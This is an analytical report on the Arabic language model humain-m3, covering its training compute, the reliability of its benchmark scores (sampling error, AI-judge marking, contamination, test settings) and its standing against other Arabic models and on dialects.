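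The ALLaM figures work out to about 1.3 tokens per word. If humain-m3's tokenizer is equally efficient, a trillion tokens is about twice as much Arabic as ALLaM 34B had. At two tokens per word it is about 1.3 times as much, and above 2.6 it is less. Comparing how much Arabic the two models were trained on therefore requires humain-m3's tokens-per-word ratio, which Humain has not published.

Humain also did not disclose how much of the text is in Modern Standard Arabic and in each dialect, how it filtered the text, or whether anyone removed questions that appear in the public tests it later used to score the model. It did not name the chips or the country where the training took place, which would matter for American chip rules. Smaller Arabic projects have disclosed more. Abbas and colleagues, for example, state that they used 256 Nvidia H100 chips at the Qatar Computing Research Institute.

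### How much computation did it take?

A standard rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token. Two of these are for making the prediction, and about four are for working out how to shift the parameters. For humain-m3 this gives:

6 × 23 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ operations

The same rule allows a comparison with other Arabic models whose developers published token counts:

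| Training | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| humain-m3, Arabic stage | 23 billion | 1 trillion | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| ALLaM 7B, both stages | 7 billion | 5.2 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| ALLaM 7B, second stage only | 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 5.0 × 10²² |
| Fanar-27B, adaptation | 27 billion | 120 billion | 1.9 × 10²² |

By this estimate, the Arabic stage of humain-m3 needed less computation than training the much smaller ALLaM 7B from scratch. Most of the computation behind humain-m3 probably went into MiniMax's earlier training of M3.

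An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second in the number format commonly used for training, but chips don't reach their peak in practice. ALLaM 7B's developers report averaging about 42% of that peak. At that rate, the Arabic stage would take about 92,000 chip-hours, or 15 days on 256 chips.

This estimate is probably low, because mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently. The chips have to keep sending tokens to experts on other chips. At 20% efficiency, the total rises to about 194,000 chip-hours. Replay would raise it further. If Arabic made up only 40% of the text, as in the first Fanar model, the whole mix would be 2.5 trillion tokens and training would take about 480,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the computing would cost roughly $280,000 to $1.5 million. Failed runs, data preparation, post-training and staff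 would add to that, but even the upper figure is about 0.5% of what MiniMax spent on research and development in the first half of 2026.

The calculation does not show who did the work. A cluster the size of Qatar's could have finished the version that needs the least compute in about two weeks and the one that needs the most in under three months, so Humain could plausibly have done the work between June and September.

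### Who did what?

Side by side, the conflicting accounts of the Arabic training look like this:

| Account | Who developed or trained the Arabic model | Term for the training |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's announcement | Commissioned by Humain, delivered by MiniMax | Further pretraining |
| Xinhua, via 财闻 | A Chinese company, commissioned by Humain | Further pretraining |
| 刘 | Not specified | Post-training |
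| 王 | Humain's team | Secondary training, then post-training |
| LLM Reference | Humain | Post-training |

孙 (2026), in *沙特HUMAIN基于MiniMax M3推出阿拉伯语大模型*, a report for the Shanghai Securities News, also credits Humain with the Arabic training and calls it post-training.

The Chinese reports that depart from Humain's account probably share a source rather than independently confirming one another. 孙's article appeared on the morning of 4 September, about half an hour before 刘's, and the two have almost the same sentence about post-training on a trillion tokens. A day later, 王 used the same contrast as 孙 between exporting finished services and exporting a base model. All three may have worked from a briefing or text that didn't come from Humain's announcement.

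ALLaM 7B's figures support Humain's description of the trillion-token stage as further pretraining. ALLaM 7B's post-training used 7 million instructions and 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Even at 1,000 tokens each, a high estimate, the instructions would total 7 billion tokens, less than 1% of a trillion. humain-m3 presumably also went through some post-training, since people could already use it for research in September. Further pretraining can weaken a model's earlier training to refuse harmful requests, which is one reason to do safety training afterwards.

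MiniMax probably did at least most of the training. Humain's release credits MiniMax with developing the model, and MiniMax also had M3's original data and the software that trained it. Humain's side had some experience too, since the ALLaM family includes versions that the Saudi team adapted from other developers' open models. Humain also had one of the largest known collections of Arabic text, so it would have been natural for Humain to supply data and for MiniMax to train on it. Neither company has confirmed this, and a description of the data and hardware from either would do much to settle the question.

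## How did humain-m3 score on seven Arabic tests, and can the scores be trusted?

humain-m3 averaged 89.37% on seven public Arabic tests, compared with 87.34% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 87.30% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.34% for MiniMax M3 itself. All four averages come from Humain. The nine-point gain over M3 is fairly good evidence that the Arabic training worked. The two-point lead over the American models is much weaker evidence that humain-m3 is better at Arabic, because testing conditions that Humain has not published could produce a lead of that size.

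The announcement that GDN Online carried does not name the tests, the rival models or any score. Humain included a performance chart in its press release, and Dou attributes the 89.37% to the company's website. 硅星人Pro reported the American models' averages and the gain over M3. It is unclear whether Humain or MiniMax ran the tests.

### The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard

All seven tests appear on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that began in May 2024. Hugging Face, a group called 2A2I and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, founded it. Before then, most developers of Arabic models published their own scores. For some earlier rankings, developers ran the tests themselves and sent in a file of results that nobody could verify, according to Hugging Face's *The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard 2* (2025).

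The new leaderboard runs the tests itself. A developer uploads a model to Hugging Face and submits it, and the leaderboard's software tests every model on the same questions, using hardware that TII pays for. In less than seven months, more than 180 organisations submitted over 700 models.

The second version, from February 2025, dropped machine-translated tests and tests on which models had reached near-perfect scores. Llama-3.3-70B then took first place from calme-2.1-qwen2.5-72b, and Qwen2-72B overtook the newer Qwen2.5-72B among models without chat training. Some of this may be because the second version ranked fewer models, starting with 80. Even so, close rankings can depend on which tests someone chooses to average.

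humain-m3 could not enter this leaderboard in September because its weights were not on Hugging Face. ALLaM was missing in February 2025 for the same reason, as Hugging Face told a reader who asked. Humain's figures are therefore scores on the leaderboard's tests, but they are not leaderboard results.

Stanford University hosts a second ranking, *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025), which uses the same seven tests as Humain. Both omit Belebele, a reading test on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard that has a section in dialect. The matching lists suggest that Humain or MiniMax may have used HELM's free software, but neither company has confirmed it.

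### What the seven tests ask

| Test | Material | Form of answer | humain-m3's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlGhafa | Existing Arabic datasets, including facts and opinions | Multiple choice | 86.45% |
| ArabicMMLU | Almost 15,000 questions from school exams, in 40 tasks | Multiple choice | 90.70% |
| Arabic EXAMS | High school exams in various subjects | Multiple choice | 67.67% |
| MadinahQA | Arabic language and grammar | Multiple choice | 95.44% |
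| AraTrust | 522 questions on safety and truthfulness | Multiple choice | 97.53% |
| ALRAGE | Questions about passages from 40 Arabic books | Written answer, marked by an AI model | 94.63% |
| Translated MMLU | English test with 57 subjects, translated by people | Multiple choice | 93.20% |

Humain did not write these tests, which is a reason to trust the scores more. Four come from Abu Dhabi: AlGhafa from TII, ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA from the university MBZUAI, and the MMLU translation that the company Inception made for the Jais models.

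AlGhafa collects questions from older language datasets. Several of its parts test sentiment. A typical task would be to decide whether a hotel review is positive, negative or neutral. The first version of AlGhafa also contained translated material, but the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard uses only six parts, all originally in Arabic.

ArabicMMLU and Arabic EXAMS consist of real exam questions, such as multiple-choice physics problems. ArabicMMLU covers different levels of schooling and draws on exams from North Africa, the Levant and the Gulf. Arabic EXAMS, the Arabic part of a multilingual collection from 2020, covers only high school.

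MadinahQA's questions are more like those in a language lesson. One might be about which ending a noun takes after a preposition, which ordinary Arabic writing often doesn't show because it leaves out short vowels.

AraTrust's human-written questions include direct attacks, indirect attacks and harmless requests that contain alarming words. "How do I kill a frozen program?" would be an example of the last kind. The model only has to pick the best answer from a list, so a high score doesn't show that it would refuse a harmful request in conversation.

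Translated MMLU measures how well a model can use general knowledge in Arabic. The original test is American, and some of its questions cover American law and history. A model can do well on those questions with little knowledge of the Arab world.

### What goes into the average

Humain's average of 89.37 is correct, since the seven scores add up to 625.62. The average gives every test the same weight, however many questions it has. If each score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, one AraTrust question affects the average about 29 times as much as one ArabicMMLU question.

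humain-m3 came first on five of the seven tests, according to 硅星人Pro, which doesn't name the other two. Its low score on Arabic EXAMS is no proof that it lost there, because the other models may have found that test hard too.

humain-m3's lead over Opus 5 adds up to 14.2 points across the seven tests. If it leads by about two points on every test, it is slightly better at many things. But the lead could also come from a single test, with the two models tied on the rest. That would mean humain-m3 has one strength, or that the test has a fault that affected Opus 5. The American models' scores on each test would show which explanation is closer.

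Five of humain-m3's seven scores are above 90%, so a better model could not score much higher on those tests. On AraTrust, a perfect score would be only 2.47 points higher. Hugging Face removed tests from the first leaderboard for this reason, and several of the remaining tests now have the same problem.

### Could the lead be luck?

A test contains only some of the questions that its authors could have written, and a different selection would give a slightly different score. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, which measures this variation, is:

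SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For humain-m3 on AraTrust, the standard error is √(0.9753 × 0.0247/522) = 0.0068, or 0.68 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 1.3 points in either direction.

A comparison of two models has to account for the error in both scores. A rival two points lower on AraTrust, at 95.53%, would have a standard error of 0.90 points. The standard error of the difference would be √(0.68² + 0.90²) = 1.13 points, which gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. A two-point lead on this test alone amounts to about ten questions and could easily be due to chance.

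The average is more reliable because it uses far more questions:

SE of the average = (1/7) × √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE₇²)

If each test had only 500 questions, far fewer than ArabicMMLU has, the standard error would be about 0.5 points for humain-m3's average and about 0.7 for the difference between two models. The margin of error on that difference would be 1.4 points, less than the lead of 2.03. The real margin is probably smaller still, because all the models answered the same questions, and questions that were hard for one model were often hard for the others.

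Luck in the choice of questions therefore probably doesn't explain the lead. But the formula assumes that the tests are sound and that every model was tested under fair conditions. Adding more questions would not correct a wrong answer key or an unfair setting.

The AraTrust score of 97.53% is also slightly odd, because no whole number of correct answers out of 522 gives that percentage. 509 correct answers give 97.51%, and 510 give 97.70%. The discrepancy could be harmless, since Humain may have averaged several runs or topic scores, or used a slightly different set of questions, but anyone trying to reproduce the score would need to know which.

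### How an AI judge marks ALRAGE

ALRAGE imitates a common business use of language models, in which a program searches a collection of documents and the model answers from what it finds. Since the answers are free text, the leaderboard uses another AI model to mark them:

1. The program gives the model a question and several passages from Arabic books, which a search model has selected.
2. The model writes an answer.
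3. The judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares it with a reference answer and gives a mark from 0 to 10 for accuracy, relevance and quality.
4. The program divides the marks by ten and averages them.

humain-m3's 94.63% is thus an average mark of about 9.5 out of 10, which is different from getting 94.63% of the questions right. A model that received 10 for nine answers out of ten and 5 for the rest would score 95%.

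The questions also came from an AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, and native Arabic speakers then checked them. The check makes nonsensical questions less likely, but a 72-billion-parameter model still marks the answers, and it is older and almost certainly weaker than the models in Humain's comparison. It may mark down a correct answer that goes beyond the reference answer, or favor a certain length or style.

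If the judge is equally strict with every model, the ranking stays the same, but a preference for one model's style could change it. Half a mark more per answer would add five points to that model's ALRAGE score and 0.7 points to its average across the seven tests, about a third of humain-m3's lead over Opus 5. Humain has not named the judge it used. Marking the same answers with two or three different judges would show how much the choice of judge affects the scores.

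### Errors in the questions and answers

AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues argue in *QIMMA قِمّة ⛰* that most Arabic tests have never been checked for quality and contain translation bias and labelling errors. For their leaderboard, they clean the questions before testing any models and publish each model's answers so that others can check the marking.

If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. To score higher, it would have to match some of the key's errors, either by coincidence or because the key was in its training data. humain-m3's 97.53% on AraTrust therefore suggests either that the test's key has few errors or that the model had learned some of them.

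Arabic EXAMS looks more suspicious, because humain-m3 scored 23 points lower on it than on ArabicMMLU, although both use real exam questions. ArabicMMLU includes easier questions from lower school levels, which probably explains part of the gap. Wrong answer keys or questions that refer to a missing picture could explain more of it. More of ArabicMMLU may also have been in the training text. An Arabic-speaking teacher could learn a lot by checking a hundred of the EXAMS questions that the model got wrong, but Humain would first have to publish the model's answers.

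Translation causes other errors. A question about an English pun or an American legal term may have no correct answer in Arabic, even when translated well. Hugging Face dropped machine-translated tests because of their lower quality and possible cultural bias, but kept the human translation of MMLU. Translation problems probably affect all models, though not necessarily equally. A model with a lot of English training might recognise the original question behind an awkward translation and answer it correctly.

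### Did the model see the questions in training?

All seven tests are public, and Arabic EXAMS has been since 2020. Copies of the questions, or of the school exams they came from, may well be among the trillion tokens of Arabic used to train humain-m3. A model trained on a question and its answer can reproduce the answer without being able to solve the problem.

Developers can reduce this risk by searching the training text for long runs of words that also appear in the tests and deleting the matches. This misses reworded or translated questions. Humain has not said whether anyone ran this search for humain-m3.

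A simple calculation shows how much leakage it would take to produce Humain's results. Let *p* be the score that a model would get without leaked questions, and *c* the share of questions whose answers it memorised. Its score is then:

score = p + c × (1 − p)

If humain-m3 were only as good as Opus 5, it would score 87.34% without memorized answers. To reach 89.37%, it would need to have memorized the answers to 16% of the questions (2.03/12.66). If the Arabic training had taught the model nothing except test answers, it would score M3's 80.34% without them, and it would need to have memorized 46% (9.03/19.66).

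Nobody outside the two companies knows what share of the test questions leaked into the training data. A share of 16% is conceivable for old exam questions that are widely available online, but 46% across seven different tests would be a serious failure. Leakage is therefore a much better explanation for the lead over Opus 5 than for the whole gain over M3. The American models were probably trained on some of the questions too, which would raise their scores and understate humain-m3's lead.

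Other Arabic rankings try to avoid this problem. SILMA.AI's *ABBL* has built-in checks for such leaks, which researchers call contamination, and uses 470 questions validated by people. AraGen, from Inception and MBZUAI, keeps its current questions private and changes them regularly. The American company Scale keeps its 1,000 Arabic prompts permanently private and relies on people to choose which answers they prefer.

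Public tests still seem able to separate strong models from weak ones. Hugging Face compared how five models ranked on three leaderboards (its own, AraGen and Scale's) and found a notable correlation. Llama-3.3-70B came first on the first two and third on Scale's. Five models are too few, however, to show whether a two-point difference is meaningful.

### How testing conditions change scores

Two people can give the same model the same test and get different scores, though the difference is sometimes small. Hugging Face's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* reports that TII tested its Falcon-H1-Arabic model with faster software than the leaderboard's, and the scores typically differed by less than one point. A one-point difference could account for half of humain-m3's lead, but only if all of it favoured one model.

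Errors in the software can matter more. The first Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard checked AlGhafa answers by the text of the chosen option instead of its position in the list. This lowered some weak models' scores by up to 20 points but hardly changed strong models' scores. A 20-point drop on one test lowers a seven-test average by 2.9 points.

HELM Arabic also had an error, which left out the passages that some questions in ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA refer to. Mai and colleagues reported the error on 3 June 2026 and corrected it in a new version, which changed some scores slightly. The fix came three months before Humain's announcement, so anyone who downloaded the software that summer would probably have had the corrected version.

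The most important setting may be thinking mode. HELM Arabic turns it off wherever possible and leaves out models that cannot work without it. It also gives the models no worked examples and labels the options with Arabic letters. These rules are reasonable for comparing quick answers fairly, but if Humain followed them, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the tests without thinking mode, one of their main strengths. Reasoning would help most with multi-step exam problems and less with recognising the tone of a review.

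It would be worse if humain-m3 was tested with thinking turned on and its rivals were not. Nothing suggests that this happened, but nothing rules it out either. A table that lists "Opus 5" without its thinking setting is incomplete, because the setting can affect the score.

The way the program presents a question can also affect the score. Chat models are built to read text in a certain format, with markers that show where the user's message begins and ends. For models its own team submitted, the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard used this format if the model's files included it and left it out otherwise. A model given questions in an unfamiliar format may score lower for reasons unrelated to Arabic.

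### Which rivals were missing?

Humain claimed first place among "the frontier models tested", so the claim depends on which models it tested. Press reports name only Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as American rivals. Both were sensible choices, since at their highest reasoning settings they scored 61 and 59 points on a general index from Artificial Analysis, which combines nine evaluations of economically useful tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, but the reports of Humain's comparison do not mention it.

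They do not mention a Google model either, which is a more serious gap for Arabic. Artificial Analysis' *Arabic Language* ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Pro Preview first, both with 93. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash have 92, and Claude Opus 4.5 has 91. These models are older than the ones Humain tested, but the ranking shows that Google was at least level with Anthropic in Arabic. All five are also within two points of one another, so adding one more model to a comparison could easily change the winner.

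OpenAI announced a stronger model no later than 10 September, a week after Humain's launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the most intelligent in the world. Humain could hardly have included it in its comparison, but Humain's ranking was out of date almost immediately. A buyer choosing an Arabic model in December would need a new comparison.

### What the gain over M3 supports

The comparison with M3 avoids several of these problems. The two models have the same size and basic design, so most of the difference between them should come from what MiniMax and Humain did after M3 was finished. Leaving out Gemini also doesn't affect this comparison.

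If ALRAGE marks are treated as shares of correct answers, M3 got about one answer in five wrong and humain-m3 about one in nine. The later training therefore reduced errors by 46%. Compared with Opus 5, humain-m3 made only 16% fewer errors.

M3's average of 80.34% is also plausible. The best open-weight model on HELM Arabic in December 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, scored 78.6%, and a strong open-weight model from the following June could well have scored slightly higher. This is only a rough check because the test conditions may have differed, but at least M3's score isn't suspiciously low.

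Part of the gain may still come from answer formatting rather than better Arabic. M3 might have picked the right answer but written the Latin letter B when the scoring program accepted only an Arabic letter. It might also have given a long explanation from which the program could not extract a choice. A small amount of post-training would fix either problem, without training on a trillion tokens. A tester could check for this by first showing M3 a few solved questions in the right format. If its score then rose by five or six points, most of the gain would be due to formatting.

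The average also doesn't show what improved. A large gain on MadinahQA would point to better grammar, and one on ArabicMMLU to more knowledge of what Arab schools teach. If most of the gain came from Translated MMLU, the model would mainly have become better at using knowledge from other languages in Arabic. M3's score on each test would show where the gain came from.

The most convincing test would use questions written after training ended. School exams from 2027 would be ideal, because ministries write new ones every year and teachers know the correct answers. If humain-m3 still led M3 by about nine points on those exams, memorised answers could not explain the lead.

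### Has anyone reproduced the scores?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of humain-m3. Researchers could have tested it in September without downloadable weights, because they had access to the preview and HELM's software can also test models whose weights are private. The preview's safety training was unfinished, though, so its scores might differ from the final version's.

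The size of humain-m3 is another obstacle. It is several times larger than the largest model on the first Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, which had somewhat over 70 billion parameters. More than half of the models there had fewer than 7 billion. A university group would probably find it easier to pay for access to humain-m3 than to run it.

Humain could remove much of the doubt without running new tests by publishing every request and answer for its four models, as HELM Arabic does for the models it covers. Readers could then see which thinking settings Humain used, who graded the ALRAGE answers, and on which two tests humain-m3 did not get the top score.

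M3's weights have been public since June, so anyone with enough computing power could start checking Humain's scores by running M3 on the seven tests, once with thinking on and once with it off, and comparing the averages with Humain's 80.34%. If only one average came close, that would strongly suggest which setting Humain used for M3, and probably for the other models too.

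## How does it compare with other Arabic models, and does it handle dialects?

In published results, humain-m3 scores about nine points higher than Arabic-DeepSeek-R1 and Jais 2, two of the strongest open Arabic models. Ordinary differences in testing are unlikely to explain such a large lead, but much of it seems to come from general knowledge that MiniMax M3 already had. None of the seven scores Humain published is for a dialect test, so they don't show how well the model handles dialects.

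### The main Arabic models in late 2026

The averages below are for the tests on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, but each team ran the tests in its own way.

| Model | Parameters | Starting point | Access | Average | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| humain-m3 | 428 billion (23 billion active) | MiniMax M3 | Research preview from September | 89.37% | Seven tests, settings unpublished |
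| Arabic-DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | DeepSeek-R1 | Described as open source | 80.18% | Seven tests, answers taken from the model's written text |
| Jais 2 70B | 70 billion | From scratch | Open weights | 79.36% | Six tests, without ALRAGE, on the leaderboard's software |
| Falcon-H1 Arabic 34B | 34 billion | Falcon-H1 | Open weights | 75.36% | Leaderboard tests on faster software |
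| Fanar-27B | 27 billion | Gemma-3-27B | Online platform and API | 69.40% | Leaderboard tests, no worked examples |
| ALLaM 34B | 34 billion | From scratch, according to Humain | Humain Chat | None | A check on MMLU, score not given |

Jais 2 comes from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, the Emirati company Inception and the American chipmaker Cerebras. According to *Jais 2* (2026), the developers trained the model on more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic and another 1.6 trillion of web text, mathematics and code. Its licence allows commercial use. Its main practical limit is a context window of 8,192 tokens, less than 1% of M3's.

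Accounts differ on how TII trained Falcon-H1 Arabic. The institute's post on Hugging Face describes training on about 300 billion tokens, in an almost equal mix of Arabic, English and other languages, to preserve what Falcon-H1 could already do. That sounds like continued pretraining, but the developers of Arabic-DeepSeek-R1 say TII trained the model from scratch. The table's average for the model is the one IT Brief New Zealand attributes to TII.

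Arabic-DeepSeek-R1 shows how little new text an adaptation can use. Singh, Garikipati and colleagues (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling*, trained it on 372 million tokens, about 1/2,700 of the Arabic text that went into humain-m3. They left DeepSeek-R1's own parameters unchanged and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small correction to a large table of parameters *W*:

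W_new = W + BA

Here *B* and *A* are two thin tables. If *W* has 6,144 rows and 6,144 columns, it contains about 37.7 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* and *A* together contain 196,608, and training changes only those.

The training examples included reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote in four steps: identify the problem and the rule that applies, eliminate tempting wrong answers, check the Arabic grammar of the chosen answer, and state it. The model's average score rose from 73.62% to 80.18%. Its largest gain was 15.5 points on translated MMLU, while its ALRAGE score barely changed. It gained 8.7 points on MadinahQA, the grammar test, which fits the purpose of the grammar step.

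Fanar-27B's results on these tests are more disappointing. Abbas and colleagues, who built Fanar, found that it scored 1.6 points lower than the chat model Google built from the same base, which scored 70.95%. Fanar beat Google's model on ArabicMMLU and on a separate Arabic language test, so its extra training helped with some kinds of Arabic but didn't raise the overall average.

There is no average to compare for ALLaM 34B. Humain wrote in 2025 that the Canadian AI company Cohere had verified it on MMLU as the most advanced Arabic model built in the Arab world, but gave no score. The older, open-weight ALLaM 7B scored 67.98% in Abbas and colleagues' tests, but that is weak evidence of how a model nearly five times its size would perform.

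Arabic.AI's LLM-X might also belong near the top. In December 2025, Mai and colleagues reported that it had the highest average score on HELM Arabic and came first on six of the benchmark's seven tests. However, Arabic.AI helped produce that ranking, and most of the models in the table above are newer.

K2 Horizon, released in the United Arab Emirates on the same day as humain-m3, includes its training data, code and logs along with its weights. Outsiders can therefore search its training text for test questions, which only Humain and MiniMax can do for humain-m3.

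### Which scores can stand beside humain-m3's?

Jais 2 is the most useful comparison because its developers used the leaderboard's own software and published every score. They also tested Llama-3.3-70B, which averaged 74.23% on the six tests. The public leaderboard's scores for Llama average 74.24%, so the two sets of results can be compared directly.

Without ALRAGE, humain-m3's average is 88.50%, or 9.1 points above Jais 2 70B. The lead varies greatly between tests:

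- **Translated MMLU:** 25.0 points
- **ArabicMMLU:** 10.4 points
- **MadinahQA:** 7.5 points
- **AraTrust:** 6.1 points
- **Arabic EXAMS:** 3.8 points
- **AlGhafa:** 2.0 points

Almost half of the total comes from a translated version of MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge. On AlGhafa, whose material was originally in Arabic, a model with a sixth of the parameters scores nearly as high as humain-m3. humain-m3 may therefore offer little benefit to a company sorting Arabic customer reviews, but it could be much more useful to a student asking about organic chemistry.

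humain-m3 outscores Arabic-DeepSeek-R1 on all seven tests, by 4.6 to 14.4 points. Singh and colleagues removed text that overlapped with the tests from Arabic-DeepSeek-R1's training data, but Humain has not said whether anyone did this for humain-m3. The comparison with Falcon-H1 Arabic is rougher, but the 14-point gap is much larger than the difference TII usually saw between scores from its own software and the leaderboard's, which was less than one point. Fanar's average is useful mainly for comparing it with the other models that Abbas and colleagues tested.

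A single difference in method can change a score by far more than these leads. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B averages 41.17% on the public leaderboard, but Abbas and colleagues measured 64.85% on the leaderboard's tests. Singh and colleagues explain why this can happen to models that write out their reasoning before answering. On multiple-choice questions, the leaderboard's default method scores each option by its probability as the immediate continuation of the question, but at that point these models would normally start reasoning instead of writing "B". Qwen3-32B's results fit this explanation. It scored 31.46% on ArabicMMLU and 80.66% on ALRAGE, where it could write a full answer.

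M3 also has a thinking mode, so if humain-m3 enters the leaderboard and scores far below 89%, the first thing to check is whether the software interrupted its reasoning.

### What should size alone contribute?

Models of different sizes from the same family give a rough estimate of how much scores rise with size. Jais 2's average rose from 72.40% at 8 billion parameters to 79.36% at 70 billion, or about 2.2 points per doubling. Falcon-H1 Arabic gained 3.9 points between 7 and 34 billion, or about 1.7 per doubling. Going from 70 to 428 billion takes 2.6 doublings, so the same trend would add between four and six points.

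That is probably too generous for a mixture of experts. humain-m3 uses 23 billion parameters per token, a third as many as Jais 2 70B. A common rule of thumb treats such a model as equivalent to a dense one whose size is the geometric mean of the two counts:

√(428 × 23) ≈ 99 billion

By that measure, humain-m3 is only half a doubling larger than Jais 2 70B and should gain about one point.

Size also doesn't reliably predict scores across model families. Before its Arabic training, DeepSeek-R1 had almost ten times as many parameters as Llama-3.3-70B but scored slightly lower on the seven tests, at 73.62% against 74.47%. M3 scored 80.34% by Humain's measurement, already level with Arabic-DeepSeek-R1. It is therefore better to expect a strong 428-billion-parameter model from mid-2026 to average about 80% without any special work on Arabic. humain-m3 gained nine points over M3, and size explains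 none of that gain.

### How far speech is from written Arabic

Modern Standard Arabic is the language of newspapers, textbooks and official letters. People learn it at school, while at home they speak a dialect, which is also what many of them type in messages. The differences affect very common words:

| Variety | "How are you?" (to a man) | "I want to go now" |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | *kayfa ḥāluka* | *urīdu an adhhaba al-ān* |
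| Saudi | *shlōnak* | *abgha arūḥ al-ḥīn* |
| Egyptian | *izzayyak* | *ʿāyiz arūḥ dilwaʾti* |
| Levantine | *kīfak* | *biddi rūḥ hallaʾ* |
| Moroccan | *kīf dāyir* | *bghīt nemshi dāba* |

Grammar differs as well. The *n-* in Moroccan *nemshi* means "I", but the same prefix means "we" in Modern Standard Arabic. A model that treats Moroccan as slightly misspelled standard Arabic could mistake "I" for "we" and book a trip for the wrong number of people.

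Many people also write dialect in Latin letters, using digits for Arabic sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks. This is called Arabizi. The Egyptian sentence in the table might appear as "3ayez aroo7 delwa2ty". A tokenizer splits this into different tokens from the same sentence in Arabic script, so a model needs examples of both. Speakers may also mix in English or French words, especially in North Africa and Lebanon.

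Developers now collect dialect text deliberately. Jais 2's instruction data covers 17 dialects and Arabizi, and TII says it greatly expanded the dialect sources for Falcon-H1 Arabic. But the social media and dialect category made up only 2.3% of Arabic-DeepSeek-R1's training set, or 8.6 million tokens.

### What dialect tests have found

Good results on the leaderboard do not guarantee good results in dialect. TII reports that its 3-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 Arabic averages about 62% on the leaderboard's tests and the 34-billion version about 75%. On AraDiCE, which tests Egyptian and Levantine dialects and knowledge of Arab cultures, the same two models scored around 50 and 53. The 7-billion version scored in the mid-50s, higher than the 34-billion version.

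How well a model handles dialect also depends on the kind of question. Abbas and colleagues tested Fanar-27B on PIQA, which asks which of two solutions to an everyday physical problem would work. It scored 85.9% in English, 68.1% in Egyptian and 63.7% in Levantine. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing in Egyptian and more in Levantine. On MMLU's academic questions, it scored 66.0% in Egyptian and 68.1% in Levantine, close to its 67.4% in Modern Standard Arabic translation. One possible reason is that exam questions keep their technical terms in any dialect, while a question about unblocking a sink uses household words that vary by dialect.

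Models struggle even to recognise a dialect. *Jais 2* reports a test with 56,000 examples, partly from social media, in which a model reads a sentence, such as an Egyptian one saying that $350 is over the speaker's budget, and chooses among five varieties of Arabic. Jais 2 70B did best among the open models tested, with 59.8% correct, while ALLaM 7B got 48.1%. In the part covering dialects from 25 cities, Jais 2 70B identified 88.9% of the Moroccan sentences and 87.4% of the Egyptian ones, but only 23.7% of the Saudi ones, hardly better than guessing. Some short sentences are probably correct in both Saudi and Gulf Arabic, which the test counts as different answers. The result still matters to a Saudi company, because a model that does well in Egyptian, the dialect of most Arabic films, may not do well in the dialect spoken in Riyadh.

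Translation scores need particular care. Researchers often use BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. *Jais 2* says that Jais 2 70B had the best result among open models in one test of translation into dialects, but the paper's table shows Llama-3.1-70B ahead, 25.2 to 19.7. Even the small Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than GPT-5, 17.9 to 15.3.

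Copying is the likely explanation. Part of the test involves translating from Modern Standard Arabic, and some reference translations are close to the original, so a model that changes almost nothing can score well. Llama-3.1-70B scored 73.4 when translating from Modern Standard Arabic into Saudi dialect, which is remarkably high for BLEU. When it translated from English and couldn't copy the original, its average fell slightly below Jais 2 70B's. BLEU can therefore penalise a model for writing real dialect.

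*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) scores GPT-5, a leading general model, for 11 countries using both BLEU and an AI judge, and the two methods rank the countries differently. On BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored highest for Egypt (0.366), followed by Saudi Arabia (0.342), and lowest for Tunisia (0.158). Syria was in the bottom three by BLEU but had the judge's highest overall mark, 4.81 out of 5. Saudi Arabia came sixth with 4.51. The judge marked GPT-5 somewhat lower on North African Arabic, with 4.4 to 4.5 for Morocco, Algeria, Libya and Tunisia, compared with about 4.6 to 4.8 for Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and the Palestinian territories.

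A small Arabic model can compete best with a large general one on cultural knowledge. The Jais team wrote 1,597 multiple-choice questions about Arab cooking and had people check them. On questions about where a dish comes from, ALLaM 7B scored 80%, Llama-3.3-70B 58% and Jais 2 70B 85%. But Jais 2 70B scored only 50% on whether a dish complies with religious rules, while Google's Gemma-3-27B scored 82.6%. Training on a lot of Arabic text evidently teaches a model where dishes come from more reliably than whether they comply with religious rules.

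### What evidence supports Humain's dialect claim?

Humain reportedly claims that humain-m3 covers four families of dialects, but the test results it published do not show this. 王's list of the areas covered by the seven tests does not include dialect. Some of the reviews in AlGhafa may be in dialect, but an overall score can't show how the model did on them.

*UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* tested Humain's earlier model through the Humain Chat app and gave it 4.21 out of 5 for dialect, the lowest of the six scores it reports. The model got 4.74 for Modern Standard Arabic and 4.92 for switching between languages. The low dialect score is a reason to want more evidence on how humain-m3 handles dialects. But the test covered the app, which can also search the web, and humain-m3 is built on a different model, so its weak points may be elsewhere.

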